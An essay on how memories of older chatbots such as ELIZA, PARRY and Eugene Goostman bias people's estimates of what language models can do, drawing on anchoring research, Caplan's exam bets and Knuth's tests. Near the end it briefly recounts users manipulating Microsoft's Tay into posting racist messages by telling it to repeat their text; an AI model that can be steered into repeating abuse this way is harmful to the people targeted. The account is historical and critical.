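# How old chatbots shape judgments of what language models can do

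## What anchoring is, and when a low opinion of a chatbot is an error

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in writing. Programmers have built chatbots since the 1960s, on very different principles, and people judge a new one partly by those they have already used. They can overestimate a simple program because it writes fluently, or mistake a capable one for another of the simple programs they remember.

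The psychologist Robert Epstein once overestimated a program. In the early 1990s he had directed the Loebner Prize, an annual contest in which judges try to tell programs from people. *From Russia, with Love*, his article in Scientific American, describes how he later spent nearly four months exchanging affectionate emails with "Ivana", whom he had found on a dating site. Her letters dwelt on her mother and friends and ignored his questions. When she mentioned a January walk in a park in Nizhny Novgorod, he looked up the weather and found heavy snow and 12 degrees Fahrenheit. He then sent her a line of random keystrokes and received another long letter about her mother. Epstein concluded that Ivana was a program, though the keystrokes showed only that no person was reading his emails. He blamed his mistake partly on wishful thinking and partly on Ivana's clumsy English, which had lowered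 his expectations.

The economist Bryan Caplan, of George Mason University, made a misjudgment in the other direction. In January 2023 he reported in *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D* that OpenAI's new chatbot had scored 31 out of 100 on his labor economics exam. He then bet Matthew Barnett, a researcher who studies trends in AI, $500 that no AI would earn an A on at least five of six of his midterms by January 30, 2029 (*AI Bet!* sets out the terms). Within three months a reader had given the same exam to a newer model, GPT-4, which scored 73, an A that would have placed it fourth in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he would not have been surprised by a C that year, a B in three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. He had graded the first chatbot accurately but underestimated how quickly later models would improve.

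Computer scientists call Epstein's kind of mistake the ELIZA effect, which means reading more understanding into a program's words than the program has. The name comes from ELIZA, a 1966 program that turned its users' own sentences into questions. The reverse ELIZA effect is dismissing a new system as the same trick as an older, simpler one without checking what the new one can do. Caplan does not quite fit that description, because he did check, but he underrated programs he had not yet seen.

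A program can also look simpler than it is when nobody is comparing it to an older one. Noah Wardrip-Fruin, in *Three Play Effects* (2007), gave the example of Tale-Spin, a story generator that James Meehan described in 1976. In one of its stories, a hungry bear asks a bird where to find honey. The program works out what would follow if the bear believed various things about honey, finds that the bird wouldn't benefit either way, and has the bird lie. None of this shows in the story, and literary critics, looking at the stories, often came close to ridiculing the program. Tale-Spin was the first major program of its kind, so comparison with a predecessor can hardly explain their verdict.

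### Two kinds of program with one name

A scripted chatbot follows rules that a programmer wrote in advance. It searches the user's message for a keyword or pattern, picks a matching reply template, and often fills it with words the user typed. If nothing matches, it falls back on a stock phrase. A language model composes each answer a piece at a time instead of choosing from prewritten replies. Its developers train it on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. The word "chatbot" covers both because it describes what the user sees, a typed message and a typed reply, not how the program produces the reply.

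In 1968 the computer scientist Donald Knuth's father, who was about to travel to Japan, asked ELIZA where and when the sun would be directly overhead there on July 4. ELIZA replied "Why do you ask?" In April 2023 Knuth had a graduate student put the same question to ChatGPT, which named the city of Kagoshima and gave a latitude, a longitude and a time (Knuth 2023). This was wrong, because the sun is never directly overhead that far north. Someone who treats both failures simply as chatbots getting things wrong misses that ELIZA had no means of attempting the question, whereas ChatGPT made a mistake about astronomy that a better model might avoid.

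### Anchoring on a number and on an example

Anchoring means starting an estimate from an available value or example and adjusting too little away from it. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the best-known demonstration. Participants estimated percentages, such as the share of United Nations members that are African countries. Before each estimate, the experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of them to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants first said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who got 10 and 45 percent among people who got 65, even though the number on the wheel carried no information about the answer. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

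The starting point can also come from a person's own half-finished reasoning. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. If students multiply the first few numbers and extrapolate, those who start with the large numbers should give higher estimates. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320, so both groups adjusted far too little from their starting points.

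A remembered chatbot is a less precise starting point than a number. Tversky and Kahneman tied anchoring mainly to numerical prediction, where the starting value and the answer lie on the same scale, so "too little adjustment" has a plain meaning. No such scale connects ELIZA to an estimate of what a new model can do. The person judging first has to decide how alike the two programs are, and in what respect. In the same paper, Tversky and Kahneman use other terms for this kind of judgment: representativeness, which is judging whether a thing belongs to a class by how closely it resembles the class, and availability, which is judging by the instances that come easily to mind. Someone who says "it's just another chatbot" may have put the new program in the wrong class without adjusting from any starting point.

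An old chatbot may also raise someone's opinion of a newer one, since a mediocre program can look brilliant to a person who remembers only ELIZA. And an old chatbot's failures, unlike a number from a wheel of fortune, are weak evidence of what later chatbots will do badly. A sensible person should therefore give them some weight, though it is hard to know how much.

### Four reasons for a low rating

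Anchoring in the strict sense means adjusting too little from a starting estimate. Someone who remembers a scripted helper on a bank's website that misunderstood every request accepts that the new model must be better, but raises their estimate by less than the evidence warrants. Caplan's expectations can be read this way, since he began at a D and moved up about a grade at a time.

A low rating may instead be a stale impression, a belief about current systems that someone formed by using a model that has since been replaced. In April 2023 the economist Steven Landsburg reported in *ChatGPT fails economics*, a post on his blog The Big Questions, that ChatGPT had failed an economics exam. A reader commented that ChatGPT had also failed a simple game theory problem of the reader's own, but that GPT-4 had solved it. Landsburg's result was true of the program he tested, but a better program was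 already available.

Knuth's opinion also became outdated, though over a longer time. His sun question was one of twenty he asked ChatGPT. He thought the prose in its answers was better than 99 percent of what people write, but he also found that it had confidently invented the structure of a novel, giving it 51 chapters when it has 77. His 2023 opinion fairly described the program he tried. He knew that GPT-4 did better, but he decided to leave the subject to others. Then, in February 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found a construction that solved the odd-numbered cases of a problem he had been working on for several weeks. The problem was to split the arrows of a certain network into three loops, each passing through every point exactly once. Knuth supplied the proof in *Claude's Cycles* (2026) and wrote that he would "have to revise" his opinions.

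Someone can reach the same low rating because of past hype, without starting from any particular chatbot. Caplan gave this explanation himself, estimating that at least 95 percent of loudly promoted new technologies overpromise and underdeliver. In The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023), he said that he had checked earlier claims about AI and found them greatly exaggerated, and that he had won all 23 of his bets that had come due, almost always by betting against dramatic outcomes. On this account, he based his forecast on the record of other technologies, and the D was merely consistent with it. The grade-by-grade expectations fit this explanation as well as they fit anchoring, and one forecaster's numbers aren't enough to tell which is right. A reader of the bet pointed out that someone following Caplan's rule and always predicting "no" will be right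 95 percent of the time but will miss every technology that turns out to matter.

Finally, some people object on principle. In *The Mimicry Trap*, Giorgio Gilestro describes critics who dismiss each new success, from professional exams to olympiad mathematics, as "mere mimicry" without understanding. The 2021 phrase "stochastic parrot", for a program that stitches words together without reference to meaning, expresses a similar suspicion. Gilestro criticizes this response and compares it to Thomas Jefferson's dismissal of the enslaved poet Phillis Wheatley as a mere imitator. Whether or not the comparison is fair, no exam result could answer the objection, because people who hold it accept the result in advance. The objection can sound like a prediction made in *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test* (Hofstadter, 1981), where a physics student named Chris says there are things a computer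 will never be able to do. But a computer that did one of those things would refute Chris's prediction for that case.

### When a low rating is an error

Adjusting too little is an error by definition. A stale impression was not an error when the person formed it, and "the version I tried in 2023 failed" is still true. It becomes an error when the person drops the date and says "chatbots can't do this". Distrust of hype is a reasonable starting point if the base rate is roughly right for the technology in question and the person yields to good evidence, as Caplan did. The objection of principle is not an estimate of performance, whether or not it is good philosophy. It leads to a mistaken estimate only if the objector infers that a program without real understanding must fail at some task, and the program succeeds.

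A small calculation shows where the error enters. Suppose Ann wants to know whether a new chatbot can handle a certain kind of problem, which the previous one could not. If the new chatbot is only the old program under a new name, she gives it a 5 percent chance. If it is a different program, the old failure tells her nothing, and she gives it 50 percent. Suppose also that one new release in ten is in fact the old program renamed. Ann's estimate before any test should then be

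0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 50% = 45.5%.

Now she watches the new chatbot solve one such problem. A capable program would do so 90 percent of the time, and an incapable one, by luck, 10 percent. Bayes' rule, which reweighs each possibility by how strongly it predicted what happened, gives

(0.455 × 0.9) / (0.455 × 0.9 + 0.545 × 0.1) ≈ 88%.

Ben reasons as Ann does, except that he puts the chance that the chatbot is a renamed old program at 80 percent. He starts at 14 percent, watches the same success, and ends at 59 percent. He gave the new evidence its full weight, and his mistake was discounting the old failure too little.

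Carol never saw the old chatbot. She starts at 5 percent, based on Caplan's base rate, and the same success raises her rating to 32 percent. A second, unrelated success would raise it to 81. After one success, her rating is far below Ben's, but if her base rate suits the case, she has made no mistake and he has. So we can't tell from a low rating alone whether the person who gave it reasoned badly.

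Showing that a rating is distorted, then, requires a measure of what the system can do that does not depend on anyone's impression of it. Caplan's exam came close, since the questions, answer key and grading curve all existed before GPT-4 took the test. But Caplan knew whose answers he was grading, and he had already published the exam with his suggested answers, so he first suspected that GPT-4 had trained on them. He therefore tried an exam for a course he had never taught. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the highest score in the class, which makes leaked answers a poor explanation. Barnett, who had money on the other side of the bet, reported the same grade for the original exam in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. The measure must also match the claim. An economics exam can show that someone underrated a model's ability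 in economics, but it is little evidence of whether the model is useful to a plumber or a judge.

Ratings that fall below such a measure still don't show that anchoring is the cause, since stale impressions and distrust of hype also lower ratings. To isolate the effect of the old example, researchers would have to compare people who are alike except for the chatbot they have in mind, much as Tversky and Kahneman compared people given different numbers by a wheel. Any difference between the wheel groups was an error, because the numbers had no bearing on the question. An old chatbot does provide some evidence about what language models can do, so part of the difference between the chatbot groups may be justified. Only the part beyond what that evidence supports counts as distortion.

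## ELIZA and its first users, 1964 to 1976

ELIZA's lessons for later chatbots depend on how it produced its replies. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote the program between 1964 and 1966. It ran on an IBM 7094, a mainframe that about thirty people could share. The user typed a sentence on an electric typewriter and hit the carriage return twice, and the machine typed back an answer in capital letters. In his paper *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) described the method and printed a complete set of rules, so a reader can work out by hand why the program answered as it did.

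### From a sentence to a reply

ELIZA was a general program for taking sentences apart and building new ones from the pieces. The rules for a particular kind of conversation were in a separate file, called the script, which a writer could replace without changing the program. The famous script, DOCTOR, produced replies roughly like a psychotherapist's.

A script is mainly a list of keywords, some of which have a rank. When a sentence contains several keywords, the program starts with the highest-ranked one. Weizenbaum's example was "I know everybody laughed at me", in which both "I" and "everybody" are keywords. He ranked "everybody" higher because he reasoned that people who say it usually have someone specific in mind, and he wanted ELIZA to ask who that was. The highest rank in DOCTOR, 50, belongs to "computer" and "machine", which prompt questions such as "DO COMPUTERS WORRY YOU".

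Each keyword has patterns, which Weizenbaum called decomposition rules, and each pattern has reply templates, which he called reassembly rules. A 0 in a pattern stands for any number of words, including none. In a simplified example, the pattern (0 YOU 0 ME) splits "It seems that you hate me" into four parts: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The program then replaces the 3 in the template (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU) with the third part, producing "What makes you think I hate you". It needs no information about hatred to do this and would handle any other verb the same way.

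The sentence "Well, my boyfriend made me come here," from the conversation in Weizenbaum's paper, shows the whole process. The program reads from left to right. "Well" is not a keyword, so when the program reaches the comma, it discards everything up to that point. "My" is a keyword of rank 2. The program also swaps pronouns as it reads, changing "my" to "your" and "me" to "you", which leaves YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE.

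The program next tries the patterns listed under "my". The first requires a word that Weizenbaum had tagged as family, such as "mother" or "wife". "Boyfriend" has no such tag, so the pattern fails. The second pattern, (0 YOUR 0), fits any text containing "your", and the third part of the match is BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE. The first template is (YOUR 3), so ELIZA types "YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE". The reply is just the user's sentence with two pronouns changed, though a sympathetic listener might have said the same thing.

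Each time the same pattern fits again, the program uses the next template, and it returns to the first only after using them all. In the published conversation, four of the user's remarks about a mother or father trigger the family pattern, and ELIZA gives its four family replies in the order they appear in the script.

ELIZA also uses the boyfriend sentence to prepare a later reply. Whenever "my" is the top keyword, the program fills in one of four special templates and stores the result. In this case the template was "DOES THAT HAVE ANYTHING TO DO WITH THE FACT THAT YOUR 3". Twelve remarks later the user types only "Bullies", which contains no keyword. ELIZA answers such remarks with either a stock phrase such as "PLEASE GO ON" or, when a counter in the program allows it, the oldest stored reply. Here it types the stored reply, asking whether bullies have anything to do with the boyfriend.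 The program chose the boyfriend only because that reply was the oldest one stored, though the question looks like a therapist's insight.

The script also contains the answer that Knuth's father received in 1968. The keyword "when" leads to the replies for "what", the first of which is "WHY DO YOU ASK".

ELIZA's replies in the published conversation are very nearly what the program would have typed. In 2021 Jeff Shrager, who had written a popular copy of ELIZA in the 1970s, and the MIT archivist Myles Crowley found a printout of an early version of the code among Weizenbaum's papers. Lane, Hay and colleagues (*ELIZA Reanimated*, 2025) got it running on software that imitates the IBM 7094. With the script from the 1966 paper, the program reproduced the conversation except at two points, where the early code lacked features that the paper describes. It also crashed if anyone typed a number.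 The restoration confirms that the rules produce the conversation, but it doesn't show whether other conversations went as well as the one Weizenbaum chose to publish.

### Why ELIZA played a therapist

DOCTOR imitates a therapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who lets the patient lead and often repeats the patient's own statements. Weizenbaum chose the role because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without looking stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum stressed that this assumption comes from the patient, as do any knowledge and insight the therapist then seems to have. Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* quotes him as saying in 1984 that, with ten more minutes' thought,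 he might have come up with a bartender instead.

Weizenbaum (1967) wrote in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* that new users were also instructed to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist, pretend they were talking to one, and never step out of the role. When they did step out, the replies quickly got worse. Someone who confided in ELIZA was therefore at least partly following the experimenter's instructions.

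Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 that the crucial test of understanding was whether a listener could draw valid conclusions from what a speaker said, not whether the listener could keep the conversation going. If a man says that he is unmarried and later mentions his wife, the listener might conclude that he is widowed, divorced or confused. ELIZA could not reach any of these conclusions, because it threw away every sentence except the few it stored for later replies. Weizenbaum also admitted that one of the program's main objectives had been to hide its lack of understanding. A useful successor would have to show where it had misunderstood, so that people could correct it.

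By 1967 Weizenbaum had a version of ELIZA that used a little context. It could treat "maybe" as "no" after a question about the user's reasons, and as "yes" after a remark about the user's headache.

### The reactions, and who reported them

Most of what people know about ELIZA's first users comes from Weizenbaum himself. He told the best-known story, about his secretary, several times. In the 1967 version, she had watched him work on the program for a long time and then asked to try it. After typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room. He added that she knew she was talking to a machine, and he offered the story as evidence of how well the program maintained an illusion of understanding.

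Weizenbaum's later versions of the story differ in detail and tone. In a recording played on the podcast 99% Invisible, he said he invited his secretary to his office, sat her down at the keyboard and looked over her shoulder. In his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he wrote that he was "startled" by how quickly and deeply people became involved with DOCTOR. McCarty (2023), in *Weizenbaum's secretary*, quoted that passage to an online group of humanities scholars and called the anecdote "apparently true". That seems about right, because Weizenbaum first printed it within a few years of the event, when he had no warning to give, and her request is the same in each version. But there is no account from the secretary herself.

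Even if the story is accurate, it is weak evidence that she overestimated ELIZA. A person typing about private troubles may not want her employer to read them, just as she wouldn't want him to read her diary. The sociologist Sherry Turkle, who later studied how people used the program, saw many of them deliberately avoid questions that would make it produce nonsense. Those users presumably knew that its apparent understanding was an illusion.

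In his 1966 paper, Weizenbaum made the stronger claim that some subjects "have been very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. He called this a striking form of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversing in text. Researchers still use ELIZA as a baseline in such tests. If he was right, these subjects, unlike the secretary, were mistaken about what ELIZA was. But he didn't report how many there were, how long they had talked to it or what anyone had told them beforehand.

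*A computer method of psychotherapy* (Colby, Watt and Gilbert, 1966) supports Weizenbaum's account of psychiatrists who wanted to automate therapy. It appeared in a psychiatric journal the month after the ELIZA paper. Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford, had been Weizenbaum's friend and collaborator. He and his co-authors had developed their own program for patients. They wrote that it was not ready for clinical use, but that a computer might one day handle several hundred patients an hour in hospitals short of therapists. They expected computers to make human therapists more efficient, not to replace them. In 1975 the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined rows of terminals like telephone booths, where a few dollars would buy a session with a computer therapist.

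These proposals show enthusiasm, but they don't require anyone to believe that the program understands its patients. A psychiatrist could expect people to feel better after typing out their troubles to a machine that understood none of them. A clinical trial could show whether patients do feel better, but nobody ever tested ELIZA in a clinic.

The evidence is weakest for the claim that some people thought ELIZA had solved the problem of getting computers to understand language. A slide in the University of St Andrews lecture *Joseph Weizenbaum* lists this belief among the reactions that shocked Weizenbaum, and its source is his 1976 book. He doesn't complain of the belief in his earlier papers, though in 1966 he did warn that no script could extend the program's "understanding" beyond certain bounds.

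Three researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital and Harvard provide some independent support for his general picture. Gardner Quarton, Michael McGuire and Stephen Lorch used ELIZA to study conversation, and wrote in 1967 that its plausible replies often led to disputes over the computer's "alleged intelligence". The disputes imply that some people rated ELIZA too highly and others did not, but nobody counted how many were on each side.

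### "I could have written that"

Weizenbaum opened his 1966 paper by predicting that when someone explains a program clearly enough, "its magic crumbles away". The observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to one for curiosities. Weizenbaum wanted his readers to reassess ELIZA in this way, and remarked that few programs had ever needed it more.

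He was right about ELIZA. Anyone who has followed the boyfriend sentence through the rules knows that the program could not have detected a contradiction about a wife. But ELIZA deserves the lower rating because of what its rules leave out. Every program turns out to be a collection of procedures once someone explains it, so a reader who demotes ELIZA for consisting of procedures would also have to demote a chess program that beats every human player.

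Weizenbaum had expressed a similar idea in 1962, in a short magazine article about a program that played the board game gomoku. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) reprints the article's opening, in which Weizenbaum credited the AI researcher Marvin Minsky with the observation that behavior looks intelligent until people can see how it comes about, and then looks "merely mechanical". Weizenbaum concluded that anyone who writes an "artificially intelligent" program sets out to fool people. He proposed measuring the programmer's success by multiplying the percentage of observers fooled by the time they took to catch on. He was being sarcastic, but the formula shows what is wrong with judging programs this way, since a gomoku program whose workings everybody understood would score zero even if it won every game.

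The reverse ELIZA effect extends this habit from ELIZA to newer programs. Shrager came close to it in a footnote of the same 2024 paper. He wrote that language models are "essentially as lost as ELIZA" when a conversation takes a new direction or refers to something said earlier. Yet in the same footnote he explained that a language model runs the whole conversation so far through its network as it produces each word. ELIZA kept almost none of the conversation, which was the limitation Weizenbaum had singled out. By April 2024 the leading models could routinely answer questions about earlier parts of a long exchange, so Shrager was wrong about what they could do.

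His long familiarity with ELIZA may or may not have led him to this comparison. He also objected that language models have no explicit representation of meaning, a view someone could hold without ever having heard of ELIZA. He did not stay with the comparison for long. The January 2025 paper on the restored program, which he drafted, mentions the "spectacular and unexpected apparent intelligence" of language models.

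According to IEEE Spectrum, users still felt a sense of intimacy with ELIZA even after Weizenbaum told them how it worked. But Turkle met people who felt let down once they worked out its rules. Both reports can be true, since a person may stop thinking that a program is clever and still enjoy confiding in it.

### A research tool that people took for a chatbot

Shrager mainly argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for studying how people interpret, and misinterpret, what a machine types. He never meant it to be a chatbot, Shrager says, a word that did not exist until the 1990s. The title of the 1966 paper calls it a program "For the Study of Natural Language Communication". In the paper, Weizenbaum proposed letting subjects believe that a person in another room was typing the replies. Experimenters could then make the replies systematically worse to find how bad they had to be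 before subjects stopped believing this. Weizenbaum's archive also contains a signed outline for another paper, which begins with people who think the other party has understood them when it has grasped only a fragment of what they said.

Other accounts of Weizenbaum's purpose differ. According to Smithsonian magazine, he wanted to demonstrate what was technically possible, not to learn about human reactions. In interviews with the historian Pamela McCorduck, he described looking for a setting in which the program's ignorance would not spoil the illusion. Shrager calls his own reading a hypothesis. The outline is the best evidence for this hypothesis because Weizenbaum apparently wrote it to accompany the 1966 paper, before ELIZA's fame could affect his memory. He never ran the experiments, which might have provided measurements of the ELIZA effect instead of anecdotes.

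Meanwhile, copies of the program spread. Soon after the 1966 paper, Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman, wrote his own version in the programming language Lisp, and it reached universities over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In 1977 the magazine Creative Computing printed Shrager's version in BASIC, a language that came with most home computers. It was a couple of pages long, and hobbyists typed it in and adapted it hundreds of times. The original code was lost for about fifty years. Someone who remembers "playing with ELIZA" in those decades almost certainly used a copy that could only play the therapist.

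The book *Inventing ELIZA* (2026), which draws on archives at MIT, Stanford and the University of California, Los Angeles, argues that these copies made the original seem simpler than it was. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025), who wrote the book, summarized their findings in a blog post before publication. They count at least five major versions of ELIZA between 1965 and 1968 or later. The later ones could run several scripts at once and pass information between them. Teachers at MIT and Harvard used the program in their courses. Besides DOCTOR, the archives contain a script for tutoring in arithmetic, one for psychiatric research, one about a poem and one parodying Richard Nixon. The recovered code also settles small points about the method. It includes the counter that determines when ELIZA uses a stored reply, which Weizenbaum never fully explained, and it treats "but" as the end of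 a phrase, like a comma.

These discoveries show that people who use "ELIZA" as shorthand for the simplest kind of program are thinking of one script, DOCTOR, usually in a cut-down copy. They don't make DOCTOR any more intelligent, and it still puts the boyfriend sentence through the same steps. The code for the most advanced versions of ELIZA is still missing, so it is hard to say how much more they could do.

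### The 1976 book and the name of the effect

By 1976 Weizenbaum no longer regarded the reactions to ELIZA as a success. He wrote in *Computer Power and Human Reason* that a brief encounter with a fairly simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". According to IEEE Spectrum's summary, he thought that people who had come to see themselves as cogs in a large, uncaring machine were so desperate for connection that they set their judgment aside. ELIZA offers little support for such a broad claim about society. Weizenbaum's evidence was what he saw when he watched some of its users, and he had no comparison with people who lived differently or had used a different program.

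The book's moral argument does not depend on that diagnosis. Weizenbaum held that "there are certain tasks which computers ought not be made to do", whether or not they can do them, and that psychotherapy was one of them. He thought a helper had to share in the other person's experience and understand it through empathy, and he was appalled that a practicing psychiatrist would replace this with technique. Elsewhere in the book, though, he argued from the limits of computers at the time. Nobody knew how to make them wise, he wrote, so people should not give them tasks that demand wisdom. That argument would need to be reconsidered if computers' abilities changed.

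John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called Weizenbaum's book "moralistic and incoherent". He replied that using computers as therapists would be moral if it cured people. The two men could agree about ELIZA's abilities and still reach opposite conclusions, because McCarthy cared whether the patient recovered and Weizenbaum also cared whether a person or a machine had helped.

Sources disagree about who first called the users' mistake the "ELIZA effect". IEEE Spectrum credits Weizenbaum, and other accounts credit Turkle. Gruber (2026) quotes two of the standard definitions. Turkle defines the effect as a general tendency to treat responsive programs "as more intelligent than they really are". Douglas Hofstadter defined it in 1995 as reading "far more understanding than is warranted" into words that a computer has strung together.

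Both definitions treat the ELIZA effect as an error, but popular usage often does not. Smithsonian magazine, for instance, defines it as projecting human qualities onto a machine, and a third definition in Gruber's post calls it a tendency to attribute understanding and intelligence to computer systems. Under that looser definition, anyone who thinks a program understands something is under the ELIZA effect, however capable the program is, whereas Hofstadter's definition requires the critic to first find out how much understanding it is warranted to attribute to the program.

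## How experts learned to distrust talking machines, 1972 to 2019

Kenneth Colby, the Stanford psychiatrist who had hoped to automate therapy, next wrote PARRY, a program that imitated a male patient with paranoia. Over the following decades, similar programs fooled many people in short conversations but could do almost nothing else. Researchers who watched this happen became wary of any machine that talked well.

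### PARRY and the psychiatrists

Unlike ELIZA, PARRY kept track of something like a mood. *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) outlines how it worked. The program searched each sentence from the interviewer for patterns it classed as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. "You belong in a hospital" counted as malevolent because it suggested constraint. An insult raised a variable called anger, a physical threat raised one called fear, and mistrust rose with either. Friendly or neutral remarks lowered all three. The program then picked a prewritten reply that suited the topic and the levels of the variables. If anger was high and the others moderate, it might answer, "Do you know what you are doing?" A stronger version also brought up a delusion about the Mafia.

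When nothing in a sentence matched, PARRY asked what the interviewer meant, carried on with the current topic or started a new one, as a paranoid patient might. In one interview a psychiatrist asked, "Why do people stare at you?" and PARRY replied, "What about my looks?" Colby, Hilf and colleagues (1971) reported in *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation* that three clinicians who tried early versions diagnosed brain damage instead of paranoia. The clinicians had taken the program's irrelevant replies for a symptom, but the team traced them to its poor handling of language.

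For the 1972 experiment, eight psychiatrists each interviewed a real paranoid patient and PARRY by teletype. Colby and Hilf did not tell them that a program was involved, so that they would ask only the questions they would ask a patient. The researchers then mailed pairs of transcripts, one with the patient and one with PARRY, to 100 psychiatrists chosen at random from a professional directory. These judges knew that one "patient" was a program and had to say which. Of the 41 who replied, 21 (51 percent) were right. To address the possible objection that psychiatrists know little about computers, Colby and Hilf sent the same pairs to 100 members of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computing professionals. Of the 67 who replied, 32 (48 percent) were right, so both groups did about as well as they would have by guessing.

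Because the sample included only 41 psychiatrists, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 66 percent, so they may have been slightly better than chance at spotting the program. A bigger limitation is that the judges could not ask questions. The interviewers could, but had no reason to try questions that only a program would fail. Colby and Hilf conceded that PARRY would not pass if expert judges conducted the interviews themselves. The computer scientists' score suggests that knowing how programs work does little to help someone who can only read a short transcript of an evasive conversation.

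### The Loebner Prize

Weizenbaum answered the PARRY experiment with a parody. In 1974 he announced a model of infantile autism that responded exactly as he said an autistic patient does, "not at all", and could run on a typewriter with no computer attached. His picture of autism was crude, but he was right that a successful imitation proves very little when any failure can be blamed on the condition being imitated.

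The Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber, who quoted the parody in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994), called this way of excusing failures "PARRY's finesse". He had seen a program use it to win the first Loebner Prize contest, where he was a referee, at Boston's Computer Museum in November 1991. Robert Epstein, whom "Ivana" later fooled, organized the contest, and Weizenbaum sat on the prize committee.

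The committee knew that no program of the time could pass an unrestricted Turing test, so it made the test easier. Each contestant talked about a single topic of its choice. The committee found the ten judges through a newspaper advertisement, and none had special expertise in computing. They had to converse naturally, without "trickery or guile". Each judge spent about seven minutes with each of six programs and two people, ranked all eight from least to most human, and marked where the humans seemed to begin.

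Joseph Weintraub's program won, and five of the ten judges thought it was human. It used ELIZA's methods and made the same kinds of mistakes, such as turning a judge's "aren't you?" into "aren't i?" That would have exposed a program discussing wine, but this program's topic was "whimsical conversation", so the reply could pass for whimsy. When Shieber asked Weintraub how he would unmask his own program, Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, which the rules forbade. Three judges mistook a woman who was an expert on Shakespeare for a computer, at least one of them on the grounds that no human would know so much.

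Shieber objected that the contest rewarded "cheap tricks". He thought adjusting the rules wouldn't help, because any conversation test easy enough for the programs of the day would also be easy to win by trickery. He compared the contest to an imaginary annual prize for human-powered flight in Leonardo da Vinci's time. The first winner has big springs on his shoes. Nobody can invent the airfoil in a year, so everyone else builds bigger springs, and after 25 years the head of the prize committee announces that flight has made little progress.

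Epstein had said almost the same about computers after the 1991 contest, and he had a point about conversation. Wilks and Catizone wrote in *Human-Computer Conversation* that contest entries had only recently got back to the level PARRY had reached nearly thirty years before. But Shieber argued that the research that mattered, on how language works, would not show up in a yearly contest and might lead to a dramatic demonstration at some unpredictable time. Language models eventually came from research on language and machine learning, not from the contest, so anyone who had judged the whole field by its chatbots would have missed the progress that led to these models.

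The contest also produced a little evidence about how an old chatbot affects opinions of newer ones. The judges had tried ELIZA during their selection interviews, and more than one said it had raised their expectations and the contest programs then disappointed them. The new programs looked worse because the old one had seemed good, which is a contrast effect rather than the insufficient adjustment that defines anchoring. The evidence consists only of remarks from a few judges, with no comparison group that had never seen ELIZA.

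Wilks and Catizone, whose program CONVERSE won in 1997, had a higher opinion of the prize. They thought it made developers build programs that kept working whatever people typed, which academic research had neglected. But CONVERSE relied partly on PARRY's methods. It played Catherine, a 26-year-old magazine editor with strong opinions, and tried to control the conversation by ending its turns with a question, which gave judges fewer chances to ask something that would expose it. It narrowly beat a program that played a 14-year-old castaway asking for help over the internet.

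### Eugene Goostman

In June 2014, at the Royal Society in London, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced 10 of 30 judges that it was human in five-minute online chats. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in a foreign language, so that judges would forgive its poor English and its ignorance. The University of Reading announced in *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) that a program had passed the test for the first time.

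The organizers used a pass mark of 30 percent, taken from Turing's 1950 paper. Turing had predicted that by 2000 an average interrogator would identify the machine correctly no more than 70 percent of the time after five minutes of questioning. He was forecasting how good programs would become, and it is a stretch to treat his figure as a threshold for intelligence.

Experts soon disputed the result, among them Murray Shanahan, in Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*. Shieber, in *No the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), wrote that anyone with the slightest familiarity with chatbots could have unmasked Eugene quickly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *My Conversation with "Eugene Goostman," the Chatbot that's All Over the News* that he did so with one question, asking which was bigger, a shoebox or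 Mount Everest. Eugene replied that it couldn't choose right now and that it had forgotten to ask where he was from. A real 13-year-old who understood the question would know the answer. Aaronson was using a copy on a public website, though, which may not have been the version that competed in London.

Unlike the computer scientists who read PARRY's transcripts in 1972, the experts could by this time ask their own questions, and they had learned which ones to ask. Persona programs could deflect personal questions for as long as the judge tolerated it, but when asked a simple question about the world, they could only change the subject.

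### Siri, Alexa and Tay

Most people never talked to PARRY or Eugene. They were far more likely to use Siri, which Apple built into the iPhone in 2011, or Alexa, which Amazon released in 2014. These assistants turned speech into text, matched the request to one of a set of tasks, such as setting a timer, and filled in details such as the number of minutes. They answered many other remarks with a prewritten reply or a web search. Unlike PARRY, they did useful work, but users who went beyond the supported tasks soon found their limits.

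Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American on Twitter, became famous for a different failure. Microsoft launched it in March 2016 and took it offline within a day, after users had got it to post racist messages, in some cases by telling it to repeat what they had written.

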